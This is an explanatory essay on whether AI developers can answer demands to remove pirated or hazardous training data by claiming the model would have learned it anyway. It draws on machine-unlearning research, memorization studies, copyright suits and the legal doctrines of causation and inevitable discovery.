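# Would the model have learned it anyway? A test for demands to remove training data

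## What is being asked when someone says the model would have learned it anyway?

Developers train AI language models on very large collections of text, and people object to some of it. An author may complain that the developer took her book from a pirate site. A safety body may complain that certain virology papers teach a model things that would help someone build a biological weapon. Either may ask the developer to remove the material from the model, and the developer may reply that the model would have learned it anyway. The learned-anyway test is the question of whether the model would have had the same content or ability if the developer had not used the disputed data.

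The author objects to tainted data, which is training data that a developer obtained or used unlawfully, or allegedly did. The safety body objects to hazardous data, which people want removed because of what it enables a model to do, whether or not the developer obtained it lawfully. One document, such as a stolen laboratory protocol, can be both, but the two complaints usually come from different people who want different things.

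### Two demands and one reply

On 4 September 2026, the Authors Guild and its co-plaintiffs asked a federal judge in New York to rule that OpenAI and Microsoft had infringed authors' copyrights by pirating their books and copying them to train AI (Authors Guild, 2026). The defendants also filed motions. Written argument ended in November, according to the Authors Guild's *Fair Use Goes to the Judge* (2026), and the hearing has not yet taken place.

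OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) defends the training as fair use, the American doctrine that allows some copying without permission. It contains most of the premises needed to answer a request for removal, though it does not itself answer one. OpenAI says that a model can learn from thousands of texts about the American Revolution and its aftermath that John Adams was the second President. It might likewise learn from thousands of reviews, blog posts and short excerpts to connect the name Frodo Baggins with a hobbit and a magic ring. The company adds that some if not all of the 212 books in the case, or portions of them, also appear on public websites that supplied its training text, and that the books were an "infinitesimal portion" of all that text.

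A safety body, rather than an author, might demand the removal. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) considers nearly this case, with a scientific paper on designing novel viruses as the unwanted item. A developer can leave that paper out and train again, but cannot so simply leave out an ability that a model assembles from many harmless sources. For example, the contents of a high-school chemistry course are enough to derive formulas for toxic molecules, and hardly anyone would want a model without high-school chemistry. A developer could say of the virology papers what OpenAI says of Frodo, that the model would learn the same thing from the rest of the data. The general term for this is redundancy.

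A similar-sounding reply is that the *user* would have found the information anyway, with a search engine. Bogen and colleagues mention this claim and set it aside. It is about people and the public internet, so no experiment on the model's training data could settle it.

### Why a developer cannot simply delete the book

OpenAI says that training a useful language model takes hundreds of billions to tens of trillions of words of text. The model is a network of parameters, of which there may be trillions. These numbers determine its output and start out random. The training program picks an excerpt, has the model assign probabilities to the words that might come next, compares those with the word that does come next, and adjusts the parameters to narrow the difference. After millions of such steps, each with another excerpt, the parameters encode grammar, common facts and sometimes whole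 passages.

A book therefore can't be deleted from a trained model the way a clerk can erase its record from a database. Whatever the book contributed is mixed into parameters that a vast number of other texts also shaped, and Bogen and colleagues stress that there is no clean way to find and remove one training example from them.

The developer can, however, retrain the model from scratch without the examples whose effect is to be removed, which are called the forget set. This means running the same training procedure again, from random parameters, on the rest of the data. Removal is exact because the forget set played no part in making the new model, called the retrained model. Researchers often call this method the "gold standard", but it is very expensive because the developer discards all the earlier training. Some methods give the same guarantee with less recomputation, but only if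 the developer organised the original training for that purpose, so nobody can apply them afterwards to a model such as Meta's Llama 3 405B.

Unlearning means changing a trained model to remove what it learned from certain data. Approximate unlearning alters the original model and aims to get close to the model that retraining without that data would produce, using a fraction of the computation. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) restates a standard definition of "close". Training involves chance, so each procedure can produce a range of models. For any set R of possible models, the probability that retraining gives a model in R must be at most e^ε times the probability that unlearning gives one, plus δ, and the same must hold with the two procedures swapped. The smaller ε and δ are, the harder it is to tell an unlearned model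 from a retrained one.

Under this definition, removal can succeed even if the model does not fail on the forget set. If the retrained model still answers a question about the author's book correctly, then the unlearned model should too. Triantafillou and colleagues say that the procedure removes only the additional knowledge that existed because of training on the forget set. They call this narrow goal untraining, to separate it from removing a whole concept or behaviour. Even after a perfect removal, the model may therefore still be able to name the hero of the author's book, as we would expect if it would have learned the name anyway.

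### The test as a formula

Write A for the training procedure, D for the full training data and S for the forget set. A(D) is the original model and A(D∖S) is the retrained model. Let M be a score on some chosen measure, for instance the share of questions about a book that a model answers correctly. The counterfactual gap is

E[M(A(D))] − E[M(A(D∖S))]

where E is the average over random seeds, the settings that fix the starting parameters and the order in which training examples arrive. A gap near zero means that the reply is true on that measure. A large gap means that it is false.

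The answer depends on what is measured. Removing a novel from the training data might not affect a model's ability to name the hero but might make it much worse at reproducing the wording of the third chapter. A developer who reports only the first result has answered only part of the author's complaint. In the New York case, the authors' expert used more than 5.3 million prompts and got OpenAI's models to produce at most 1,899 consecutive words of *A Game of Thrones*, about 0.6% of the book. OpenAI pointed out that anyone can read those words in the book's free Kindle sample. That makes another source for the passage plausible, but it does not establish that another copy was in the training data, or that the model would have reproduced the passage from that copy alone.

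In a well-known special case, the forget set contains only one example. Feldman's *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) studies classifiers, models that attach a label to an input such as a photograph. It defines the memorization score of a training example as the probability that the model gives the example its label after training on all the data, minus the same probability after training on all the data except that example. It suggests treating a label as memorized when the score passes some fixed level such as 0.5. Triantafillou and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a cat that somebody has labelled "chair". A model can fit this label if the photograph is in the training data, but no model would come up with "chair" without it, so the score is high. Feldman describes a memorized label as one the model fits "despite being hard to predict based on the rest of the dataset",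 so it is false to say that the model would have learned such a label anyway.

Suppose a model has a 0.92 probability of answering each of two questions correctly. One is about a fact that appears in 40 training documents, one of which is disputed. The other is about a secret that appears only in a disputed document. For each question, the developer retrains the model without the disputed document.

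| Invented item | Documents containing it | Score with the disputed document | Score without it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common fact | 40 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| Secret | 1 | 0.92 | 0.01 | 0.91 |

The reply is true of the fact but false of the secret. The original model scores 0.92 on both, so nobody could have told them apart by questioning that model. The scores in the column for the model without the document do distinguish them, but a developer who has never trained such a model can only guess or estimate those scores. The result also depends heavily on the choice of forget set. If all 40 documents were pirated, from 40 different owners, each owner could be told that her document made a difference of 0.02, even if a model trained without any of the 40 would not know the fact.

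Real training data shows the same pattern. In *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) applied Feldman's score to language models and allowed any measure of performance. They used the share of next tokens (words or pieces of words) that a model predicts correctly. For each of three text collections, they trained 400 small models, each on a random quarter of about two million documents. For every document, they compared the models trained on it with the models that weren't. In the news collection, a report typed all in capitals scored 0.65, while a stock-options notice, one of many a website had generated from a template, scored 0.04. Among documents with at least one near-copy, those with more copies tended to score lower (a correlation of −0.39). This is unsurprising given the experiment's design, because if a text has 39 near-copies,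 the chance that a random quarter of the data misses all of them is about one in 75,000.

*Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) illustrates the opposite case, in which the model would not have learned it anyway, with a small task where models add up digits. The paper measures how much a model memorized an example by how much its error on that example increases when the example is left out of training. Every highly memorized example had appeared exactly once in the training set.

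A single training example can also affect answers to other questions. Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang, in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020), looked for training examples whose presence significantly changed a model's accuracy on separate test examples. They found 1,462 affected test examples, 2.92% of the test set, and 1,298 of these depended significantly on only one training example. So "it was one item among millions" is a poor argument on its own, because it will be right for most items but badly wrong for a few.

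Zhang and colleagues found that a single pair of training runs is too noisy to show the effect of one document, and their rankings of documents became stable only at around 100 to 200 models. Each of their models had about 112 million parameters. A developer with a model thousands of times larger will not train it hundreds of times to respond to one author's demand.

### Use, difference and wrongdoing

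People arguing about disputed data often treat three questions as one: whether the developer used the data, whether the data made a difference to the model, and whether using it was wrong. The learned-anyway test applies only to the second question.

The questions of use, difference and wrongdoing are fairly separate in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms* (2025), a case in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Thirteen authors sued Meta over Llama, its family of language models. Use was not in doubt, since Meta had downloaded at least 666 copies of their books and added what it downloaded to its training data. On difference, the judge cited Meta employees who thought books were the best training material they could get, and noted general agreement that more high-quality text makes a better model. This is evidence about books as a class, and doesn't show what Llama would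 have lost without these thirteen authors' books. On wrongdoing, Meta won because the authors had not offered adequate evidence of harm to the market for their books, though the judge added that such training would be illegal in many circumstances. Neither conclusion required him to decide whether Llama would have turned out the same without the plaintiffs' books.

How much a model would change without a text is a separate question from whether anyone did something wrong in obtaining it. A newspaper might license its archive to a developer and be the only source for thousands of local events. Removing the archive would then change the model a lot, even though nobody had done anything wrong. Judge Alsup's *Order on Fair Use* in *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025) describes how Anthropic acquired books from pirate sites and also bought and scanned printed books, including some of the same titles. Suppose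 that both copies of one novel went into a model's training data. Removing the pirated copy would probably change the model very little, and it would not affect whether the download was lawful.

In a copyright case over a model's output, the author has to prove copying, and independent creation is a defence. A developer might therefore retrain the model without the book, show that it still produces similar text, and conclude that the book was not the cause. Bogen and colleagues call this reasoning "tempting but incorrect", because other copies of the book, or works derived from it, may remain in the data and influence the retrained model. They are almost as critical of an author who treats a difference between the two models as proof of copying, since two training runs on identical data can also produce different output. Averaging over seeds deals with this randomness, but it can't correct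 for a forget set that left out other copies of the book.

A gap of zero also matters more to the safety body than to the author. If the gap for the virology papers is zero, removing them leaves the model as dangerous as it was, and the safety body's only complaint was the danger. The author can accept that the gap for her book is zero and still object that the developer copied it without permission. She may want payment for the copying, or even model deletion, which is an order to destroy the model because of the data used to train it.

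## Which alternative training run is the right comparison?

The counterfactual gap compares the original model with a model trained without the disputed data, but several training runs could produce the second model. Suppose a developer's training data included a pirated copy of a novel, a second copy that a fan had posted online without permission, and several hundred reviews and summaries. The model correctly answers 90% of a set of questions about the plot. The table gives invented scores for models the developer might train by the same procedure on altered data.

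| Alternative run | Score | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the pirated copy | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| Drop both copies | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Drop both copies and every review and summary | 0.02 | 0.88 |
| Replace both copies with a licensed copy | 0.90 | 0.00 |

The developer could report the first row and the author the second, and both would be accurate. More measurement would not resolve their disagreement, because it is about which run to use for comparison.

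### The listed examples or the whole subject

An author who wants her books removed can usually list them. A safety body worried about virology can list some papers, but these are only examples of the ability it wants the model to lose. Triantafillou and colleagues use this difference to distinguish untraining from concept removal. S is again the set of listed examples, and T is the set of all training examples that belong to the same subject or behaviour. Untraining aims only to match A(D∖S), whereas concept removal aims to match A(D∖T), a model that never saw any example of the subject or behaviour. The developer may have only S in both cases, so concept removal has to generalise from S to the rest of T, much as ordinary learning generalises from a sample.

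They illustrate this with a drawing that shows training examples as shapes. The forget set contains two circles and a star. Several other circles remain in the data, but few other stars. After perfect untraining, the model still gets the two circles right, because it can learn about circles from the remaining ones, but it gets the star wrong. Removing the concept "being a circle or a star" instead makes the model get every circle and star wrong, including those outside the forget set.

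In the case of the two circles, a developer can say that the model would have learned it anyway. This fully answers a demand for untraining, since there is nothing left to remove. But if the goal is concept removal, the same fact means that the forget set was too small.

If training on the listed papers neither improved a model's performance on them nor affected its other answers, the right way to untrain them is to leave the model unchanged. A safety body that asked for "unlearning" and got untraining could therefore receive the same model back, even though the developer had done the job correctly.

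The safety body also can't expect an untraining method to happen to remove what the model learned from the unlisted papers. Triantafillou and colleagues discuss experiments by Goel and co-workers on removing corrupted training data, in which untraining methods failed catastrophically when the experimenters had identified only some of the corrupted examples. The usual checks can also mislead. One tries to infer whether a given text was in the training data, but a model might pass it for every listed paper and still have learned the subject from the unlisted ones.

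Concept removal has its own difficulty because a set of samples does not determine which concept they represent. For example, ten virology papers are also ten biology papers. Some abilities have no natural T, and Triantafillou and colleagues exclude them from their definition. Their example is edge detection, which an image model may learn from almost any picture.

### Is the retrained model the right thing to aim at?

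Triantafillou and colleagues want to reserve the word "unlearning" for concept removal. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, want to reserve it for what Triantafillou and colleagues call untraining. A developer who announces that its model has "unlearned" a book could therefore mean either concept removal or untraining.

Yoon and colleagues argue that a listed forget set determines both what the developer must remove and how to check the result. A request to forget Stephen King determines neither, because it might cover his life, his novels, quotations from them or discussion of the films. Similarly, a request to forget that Paris is the capital of France doesn't settle whether the model may still say that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France. Somebody has to decide what the model should be allowed to say, and Yoon and colleagues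 would call such work suppression, editing or alignment. They also object to benchmarks that count any failure to answer as success. A retrained model may still give partly correct answers, so a model that refuses every question can score better on such a benchmark while resembling the retrained model less.

The two papers differ in substance as well as terminology. Triantafillou and colleagues still use a retrained model as the reference for the wider goal, so one can ask whether the model would have learned a whole subject anyway. Yoon and colleagues treat a demand to remove a dangerous ability as a demand about behaviour, and they don't define success by comparison with a retrained model. Their view seems closer to what the safety body wants, since the body objects only to the danger.

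Matching the retrained model can also be the stricter requirement. Yoon and colleagues describe a developer who trains a model on worked mathematical solutions generated by another company's model, without that company's permission. The new model gets better at mathematics in general, and the developer later has to remove the solutions. Checking that the model no longer reproduces them would prove little, because it could refuse those questions and keep the improved skill. Yoon and colleagues call such a skill a derived capability, one that plausibly comes from the forget set and extends beyond the examples in it. By their definition, the model must lose whatever part of the skill the retrained model lacks, even if users would rather keep it, but removal should leave the rest alone.

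A developer who says the model would have become good at mathematics anyway is making a claim about new problems, and has to test it on problems that the disputed solutions did not cover. When full retraining costs too much, Yoon and colleagues accept a stand-in, such as the best saved version of the model from before it was trained on the disputed data, as long as the developer says what the stand-in does and does not approximate. That version would also lack what the model later learned from other data, so the comparison could overstate how much the disputed solutions mattered.

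Yoon and colleagues defend the retrained model as the right reference against two objections. The first is that it may invent answers about things it no longer has evidence for, which is unwelcome if the request was meant to protect users' trust. The second is that it may still answer the questions the claimant wanted it to stop answering, because duplicates, paraphrases or independent sources remain in the data. They reply that neither problem concerns the influence of the forget set, and that someone who wants the model to stay silent whatever the source should ask for that and call it something else. If the information is in the remaining data, they write, both models "should be able to answer using authorized data".

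This is convincing as a point about definitions, but the word "authorized" is too strong, because retraining on D∖S removes only what is in S. Any other material the developer took without permission stays in the training data. The retrained model could learn as much from a pirated duplicate of the removed book as the original model learned from the first copy.

### One document or all of them

Suppose two newspapers reported the same local event, and a developer unlawfully copied both articles and trained the original model on them. A model trained on neither article has a 0.1 probability of correctly answering a question about the event. A model trained on either one, or on both, has a 0.9 probability.

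- Without the first article, the score stays at 0.9, so the gap is 0.
- Without the second article, the score also stays at 0.9, so the gap is again 0.
- Without both articles, the score falls to 0.1, so the gap is 0.8.

As with the common fact in 40 documents, the developer can truthfully tell each owner that its article made no difference. As *Integrated Influence* (2025) explains, leaving out one example removes only the information that is unique to it and keeps whatever it shares with the others. Adding up the separate effects does not help, since 0 plus 0 is not 0.8. Yet according to *STRIDE* (2026), two common families of methods for data attribution, which estimate how much particular training examples contributed to a model's behaviour, assume that separate effects do add up. (Shapley values, which average an article's effect over the possible combinations of the others, would credit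 each article with 0.4.)

Lawyers know this problem from cases about fires. In *Kingston v. Chicago & Northwestern Railway Co.*, a 1927 Wisconsin case, a fire that a railway had negligently started merged with another of unknown origin, and together they destroyed the plaintiff's property. Either fire alone would have been enough to destroy it. Under the usual legal test, an act is a cause only if the harm would not have happened without it, so neither fire counts as a cause.

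The legal philosophers H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré described a better test, which the legal scholar Richard Wright developed in *Causation in Tort Law* (1985). He calls it NESS, for "necessary element of a sufficient set". A condition is a cause if it belongs to a set of conditions that actually existed and were together sufficient for the result, but would not have been sufficient without it. The railway's fire, the dry wood and the oxygen were enough to destroy the property even without the other fire. The dry wood and the oxygen alone were not enough, so the railway's fire was a cause. By the same reasoning, so was the other fire.

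We can do the same with the articles. A model trained on all the data except the second article scores 0.9, and it scores 0.1 if we also remove the first. So the first article is a cause of what the model knows, even though removing it alone changes nothing. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) objects that the NESS test lacks a definition of "sufficient". For training data we can supply one, for instance that a set is sufficient if models trained on it score above 0.5 on average. Checking this takes a separate group of training runs for every set, or a good estimate of their results.

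We can also use NESS to find which documents to remove together. *AUDITA* (2026), a paper on tracing the causes of harm in systems of several AI agents, proves a result for simple models in which adding a factor can never undo the outcome. In these models, a factor is a NESS cause exactly when it belongs to a minimal set whose joint removal changes the outcome, where a set is minimal if every member is needed. Suppose a model can learn a fact from document A alone or from B and C together, and it trained on all three. Removing any one document changes nothing. The minimal sets are A with B and A with C, so all three documents are causes. Real training doesn't always meet the condition, since an extra document that contradicts the others can lower a score, but the example shows why a search that removes one document at a time may find nothing.

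The order of events can matter too. If one fire destroys a house before the other arrives, only the first is a cause, as Wright explains in *The Efficiency Theory of Causation and Responsibility* (1987). Similarly, a model that already predicts a text well adjusts its parameters less when it is trained on another copy, so the first copy may have a larger effect. But developers usually shuffle their data, and it would be strange for a newspaper to lose its complaint because the shuffle put its article second.

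Being a cause is not enough for liability. Wright (2003), in *The Grounds and Extent of Legal Responsibility*, describes a "no-worse-off" limit, under which a defendant does not have to pay for harm that almost certainly would have happened without wrongful conduct by anyone. The comparison therefore removes everyone's wrongdoing, not just the defendant's. If lightning had started the other fire in *Kingston*, the railway could have escaped liability by proving it. The court refused to excuse the railway merely because nobody had identified the other fire's source, since that would "make a wrongdoer a favorite of the law".

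Under this approach, if the developer copied both articles unlawfully, we should remove both and report a gap of 0.8. If it had a licence for the second article, we should remove only the first and report a gap of 0. OpenAI points out that some of the books in the New York case, or portions of them, also appear on public websites. To assess that point, we need to know whether the people who put them there had permission.

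Wright is writing about compensation, which is a different remedy from an order to change a model. His reason for removing the wrongs together still seems to apply, because otherwise a developer could use each unlawful copy as an excuse for the others, and would do better the more it had taken. The "no worse off" limit is itself disputed. Wright's *Causation (Contribution) and the "No Worse Off" Limitation on Liability* (2022) criticises a draft of the Restatement of Torts, an influential American summary of the law, for rejecting it. Without the limit, the railway could not escape liability by proving that a natural fire would have burned the property anyway.

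Some economists argue, to the contrary, that the person who started one of the two fires should not pay, because the law should not encourage people to waste money on preventing the inevitable. A developer who says the model would have learned it anyway makes much the same argument. Wright answers that the loss was not inevitable as far as the defendant could tell when lighting the fire, and that preventing both fires would not have been a waste. Similarly, a developer who downloads a pirated book without checking what else is in its training data cannot tell whether the model would learn the same material without the book.

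### Data replaced, and knowledge gained later

The alternative runs so far have left data out, but a developer who could not use a pirated book might have bought a licence instead. This is a realistic alternative, since Judge Alsup's order describes Anthropic buying some titles that it had also pirated. A licensed copy contains the same text, so a model trained on it would do about as well as the original model. The gap would be near zero even if the book were the only source for what it teaches, so this comparison can't show whether the book was redundant.

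A developer who says that it could have bought a licence is describing a world in which the author has the licence fee. Wright (2003) discusses a similar case, in which a flood from a negligently built dam destroys a house just before a fire started by lightning would have reached it. An owner without fire insurance has no claim, because she would have lost the house anyway, but an owner with fire insurance would have received a payment, so the flood left her worse off. Wright finds the same reasoning in an English case of 1506. A man moved a parson's corn into a barn to save it from trespassing cattle, and the corn perished there. The court made him pay because the owner of the cattle would have owed the parson for whatever they ate.

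The developer might instead have used the next-best data it could lawfully get. Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. Its training data contained no unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse, but it included people's own photographs, for instance from Disney World, and the model can still produce pictures that resemble him. A developer in the mathematics case might similarly say that it would have hired mathematicians to write solutions. This comparison is realistic, but it depends on guesses about what the developer would have chosen and how much it would have paid, and the developer has an incentive to guess in its own favour.

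Replacement data is also useful when the forget set is large. Leaving out one book barely changes the amount of training text, but leaving out every pirated book may reduce it a lot. The gap between the models then reflects both what the original model learned from the books and the effect of training on less text. Replacing the books with similar lawful text separates the two effects, so it would make sense to report the runs with and without replacement.

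The comparison also depends on when the model would have learned the information. The retrained model is trained only on documents that the developer had at the time of the original training. A developer may say that the same information has since been published and that its next model would have learned it lawfully. To test this claim, the developer would have to train a model on data with a later cut-off date. Wright would count later events in the defendant's favour only if they were nearly certain at the time of the harm. A fire that was minutes away would count, but a result that some laboratory might have published within a few years would not. Courts face a related question about unlawfully obtained evidence, under the name of inevitable discovery.

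Even if the information was certain to be published later, the developer had it earlier than it should have. If the only lawful source appeared 14 months after training, the model had a 14-month advantage. A gap of zero measured today would not reflect that advantage, so the natural way to answer a claim about early access is with a length of time.

### Which comparison fits which complaint

For a request to delete personal data, the right comparison is a training run that leaves out all of the person's records together and adds nothing of hers in their place. Her complaint is that she did not consent to the use of her data, so a run with a licensed copy makes no sense. Bogen and colleagues point out that it may not matter to such a complaint if the model can still infer things about her from data that the developer processed with proper consent. It can be hard to decide which data counts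 as hers, for example when she appears in the background of somebody else's photograph.

Her records have to be left out together, for the same reason as the two articles. Differential privacy, a way of training that limits how much any single record can affect a model, illustrates this. According to Triantafillou and colleagues, removing one record from a model trained this way requires no change, but for k records the bound ε becomes kε. With ε at 0.1, one record can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most about 1.1. For 20 records, the limit is about 7.4. If she is really worried that the model will reveal her health condition by combining a user's prompt with patterns from similar people, no run without her records will address that, and the developer has to control the output instead.

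An author who complains about what the model can reproduce needs a comparison run trained without any unlicensed copy of her book, including copies from other sources. Lawful reviews and summaries should stay in. Copyright protects her expression, not facts or ideas, so removing the whole subject would take away knowledge she has no right to control. Bogen and colleagues warn that keeping a model from drawing anything too similar to Mickey Mouse might mean making it unlearn other cartoon mice. Parodies and long quotations are harder to place because they may be lawful and still contain her wording, so it would be sensible to run the comparison with and without them. If the dispute is about money, the relevant alternative is a run with a licensed copy, since it shows what she should have been paid.

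The owner of a trade secret complains that a rival skipped the work of discovering it. The owner generally cannot object if the rival discovers the same information through its own research or by taking apart a product it bought. The right comparison is therefore a model built with the lawful data and research the developer would have had over time, up to the date when the model would have gained the same knowledge. A head-start injunction depends on that date, because it bars someone from using information for as long as they would have needed to get it lawfully.

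The safety body needs the run without the whole subject. Replacing the papers with licensed ones doesn't help, because a licence doesn't make a virology paper less dangerous. The safety body should also look more at the retrained model's score than at the gap, because a fall from 0.9 to 0.6 is large, but 0.6 may still be enough to help someone make a weapon. If the score is high without the listed papers and low without the whole subject, the safety body needs a longer list. If it is high in both runs, removing data on that subject will not make the model safe, and the safety body will have to ask for something else. Removal might still be worthwhile if it delays the ability, since that gives people more time to prepare defences.

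## How do courts treat gains that would have come anyway?

Police sometimes make the same argument in court that a developer makes to an author. They admit that they found evidence unlawfully but say they would have found it anyway. American courts have ruled on this argument for decades. They have also heard cases about companies that used a rival's secret to build a product they might eventually have built without it.

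### Unlawful evidence and what it leads to

The exclusionary rule stops prosecutors from using evidence at trial if the police got it by violating the US Constitution. The Supreme Court adopted the rule for federal cases in 1914 and extended it to state courts in 1961. Its main purpose is deterrence, according to Macon's *Nix v. Williams* (1985), a law review comment on the case of that name. Officers have less to gain from an illegal search if a jury will never see the results.

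The rule also covers evidence that the police found lawfully but only because of an earlier violation. Lawyers call such evidence the "fruit of the poisonous tree". In a 1920 case, federal agents took a company's records in an illegal search. A court excluded the records, so the government subpoenaed them. The Supreme Court held that the government could not use the records for any purpose, but added that the government might have been able to use them if it had learned of them from an independent source.

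The legal scholar Mark Lemley (2017) says in *The Fruit of the Poisonous Tree in IP Law* that the poisonous tree doctrine rests on but-for causation, meaning that the police would not have found the evidence without the violation. The learned-anyway test applies similar reasoning to a training run instead of a police investigation. If an officer shows that the evidence would have turned up anyway, the main reason for excluding it no longer applies.

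### The search for Pamela Powers

Ten-year-old Pamela Powers went missing on 24 December 1968 while her family was watching a wrestling tournament at a YMCA in Des Moines, Iowa. Witnesses had seen Robert Williams, who lived at the YMCA, leave with a large bundle wrapped in a blanket. He soon surrendered to the police in Davenport, and the officers who came to drive him back to Des Moines promised his lawyer that they would not question him. On the way, Detective Leaming told Williams that snow was coming and might hide the body, and that the girl's parents were entitled to a Christian burial for her. Williams then led the officers to the body.

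By then 200 volunteers were already searching the area. They stopped when Williams agreed to lead the police to the body. According to Macon, the volunteers had come within two and a half miles of it and were perhaps three to five hours from finding it.

A jury convicted Williams of murder, but in 1977 the Supreme Court held that the conversation in the car had violated his right to a lawyer. At a second trial, the prosecution did not mention what he had said or that he had led anyone to the body. It did use the body, photographs of the clothing and medical test results, according to the UNC School of Government's *The Inevitable Discovery Exception to the Exclusionary Rule*. A second jury convicted him, but a federal appeals court overturned that conviction because the state had not shown that the police acted without bad faith.

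The Supreme Court disagreed in *Nix v. Williams* (1984). According to the official summary of the case, a violation should leave the prosecution neither better nor worse off. If the volunteers would have found the body, excluding it would leave the police worse off than if they had kept their promise, so the Court accepted an "inevitable discovery" exception. It also refused to make the prosecution prove good faith, because exclusion would have the same effect whatever the detective's motives were.

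The prosecution has to prove inevitability by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that it is more likely than not. This standard of proof is easy to confuse with the inevitability that has to be proved. Suppose a judge is only 60% sure that the volunteers would have resumed their search, but certain that a resumed search would have found the body. Discovery was then more likely than not inevitable, so the prosecution should win. If the judge is instead certain that they would have resumed, but thinks the search had only a 60% chance of success, then discovery was probable but not inevitable, and the prosecution should lose.

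The same distinction applies to a model that answers every question about a book correctly. The developer might be 60% sure that a model retrained without the book would also answer them all correctly, or certain that it would answer only 60% correctly. There may be no counterfactual gap in the first case, but there is certainly one in the second.

To keep judges from guessing, the Court said in a footnote, which Macon quotes, that the exception depends on "demonstrated historical facts capable of ready verification or impeachment". When Williams spoke, volunteers were already searching and approaching the place where the body lay, and they would have carried on if he had not led the police there. Macon accepts that they would probably have found the body but denies that this was inevitable. He also points out that if the police had arrested Williams before anyone organised a search, a court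 would have had to guess how many people would have joined and where they would have looked.

Justices Brennan and Marshall dissented. They wanted the prosecution to meet a higher standard of proof, called clear and convincing evidence, because the police were relying on a hypothetical lawful discovery. Evidence of this kind, they wrote, "has not actually been obtained from an independent source".

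### When the lawful route was really taken

Courts have a separate exception for evidence that the police did obtain by an independent lawful route. The U.S. Supreme Court applied it in *Murray v. United States* (1988). In April 1983, federal agents who were watching suspected drug dealers forced their way into a warehouse in South Boston. They saw bales wrapped in burlap, left them alone and kept watch outside. About eight hours after the entry, they obtained a search warrant without telling the magistrate about the entry or what they had seen. They then went back in and seized 270 bales of marijuana.

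By four votes to three, the Court held that prosecutors could use the bales if the second search was "genuinely independent" of the first. It would not be independent if what the agents saw had prompted them to ask for the warrant, or if information from the first entry had influenced the magistrate. The Court sent the case back so a lower court could decide whether the second search met this test.

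The defendants argued that the ruling would encourage agents to search first and apply for a warrant only if they found something. The majority answered that an agent with good grounds for a warrant would be foolish to do this, because he would then have to persuade a trial judge that the illegal entry had affected nothing. Justice Marshall, in dissent, thought agents could easily do so by leaving what they saw out of the application and testifying that they had always meant to apply. He wanted a fact that a judge could check, such as whether the agents had started applying for a warrant before they went in. The majority replied that judges need not believe the agents' testimony when the facts make it implausible.

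Marshall and the majority also disagreed about which alternative history to consider. Marshall asked whether the agents would have returned with a warrant if the first search had found nothing. The majority thought this irrelevant and asked whether they would have sought a warrant if the first search had never happened. Choosing between alternative training runs raises the same kind of question.

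The doctrine of attenuation, by contrast, can apply even when the police would never have found the evidence without the violation. Under it, courts admit evidence whose connection to the violation is too weak or remote to justify excluding it. In *Utah v. Strieff* (2016), a detective stopped a man without reasonable suspicion, learned of a warrant for his arrest, arrested him and found methamphetamine on him. The Supreme Court let the prosecution use the drugs. Willamette Law Online's *Utah v. Strieff* (2016) lists three factors that courts weigh: the time between the violation and the discovery, any intervening circumstances, and the purpose and flagrancy of the misconduct. The detective found the drugs within minutes of the stop, which counted in Strieff's favour. But the warrant was valid and older than the stop, and the Court held that finding it was enough to break the causal chain,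 according to a summary by the UNC School of Government (2016).

A developer that cannot say its model would have learned something anyway might still argue that the model's connection to the disputed data is too remote to matter. For example, suppose a model trained on a pirated textbook writes thousands of practice problems, and the developer trains a second model on those problems. If the second model would be worse at mathematics without them, the textbook made a difference. No experiment can settle whether the textbook's connection to the second model is too remote, because that question is about how far responsibility should extend.

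### Does the exception reward shortcuts?

The appeals court in *Nix* had required good faith because it feared that officers would otherwise be too tempted to break the rules. If lawful work would produce the evidence anyway, an officer can skip that work and lose nothing at trial.

The Supreme Court answered that an officer who has a chance to get evidence illegally can rarely tell whether a lawful investigation would have found it, so he cannot count on the exception. If he does know that the evidence will be found lawfully, he has no reason to take the risk. The Court added that officers also face departmental discipline and civil lawsuits. Macon doubts that these penalties work, because prosecutors and jurors are reluctant to act against the police, and individual officers do not pay the costs of litigation.

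The Court's first answer is plausible for a case like *Nix*, since Leaming could hardly have predicted how far the volunteers would get. It is much weaker where the lawful discovery is routine. The police often list the contents of an arrested person's pockets or an impounded car, so an officer who expects to make an arrest can predict that someone will go through the car. Jacobi and Louthen (2022) argue in *The Corrosive Effect of Inevitable Discovery on the Fourth Amendment* that these routine searches make the exception a massive loophole. The second answer does not help much either, because the officer still learns sooner from an illegal search whether the arrest is worth making.

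Lower courts have also loosened the test. Jacobi and Louthen report that at least three federal appeals courts require only a "reasonable probability" of discovery. Many courts also consider whether officers without a valid warrant could have obtained one, and often require little more than good grounds for a warrant. This substitutes what the police could have done for what they would have done, and almost any officer with good grounds could have applied. A developer makes the same substitution when it says that it could have licensed a book.

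In North Carolina's courts, much depends on the evidence that police would have made the discovery anyway. In a 1992 case described by the UNC School of Government, officers with an invalid warrant found a pawnshop receipt for a pistol in a murder suspect's home, then went to the shop and got its records of the sale. The state's supreme court allowed the shop's records because police routinely check gun records and would have gone there anyway. The court did not require that a check already be under way. In a 2013 case, an appeals court rejected a claim that police would inevitably have found a laptop, because the prosecution had offered no evidence for it.

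Whether the objection applies to a developer depends on what it knows when it takes the data. A developer that has not looked at the rest of its data cannot predict the answer any better than Leaming could. But a developer could first train small models with and without a collection of pirated books. If the books made no difference, it would have no reason to take them, and if they did, it could not honestly say later that the model would have learned the same things anyway. So the reply in *Nix* works fairly well for a developer that has run such tests, provided that someone else can see the results.

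### Products made with someone else's property

Lemley asks what should happen when a company breaks the law in making a product that is itself lawful. Criminal courts exclude evidence that an illegal search leads to, with some exceptions. The fields of intellectual property law differ in how they treat such products, and Lemley doubts that anyone planned the differences.

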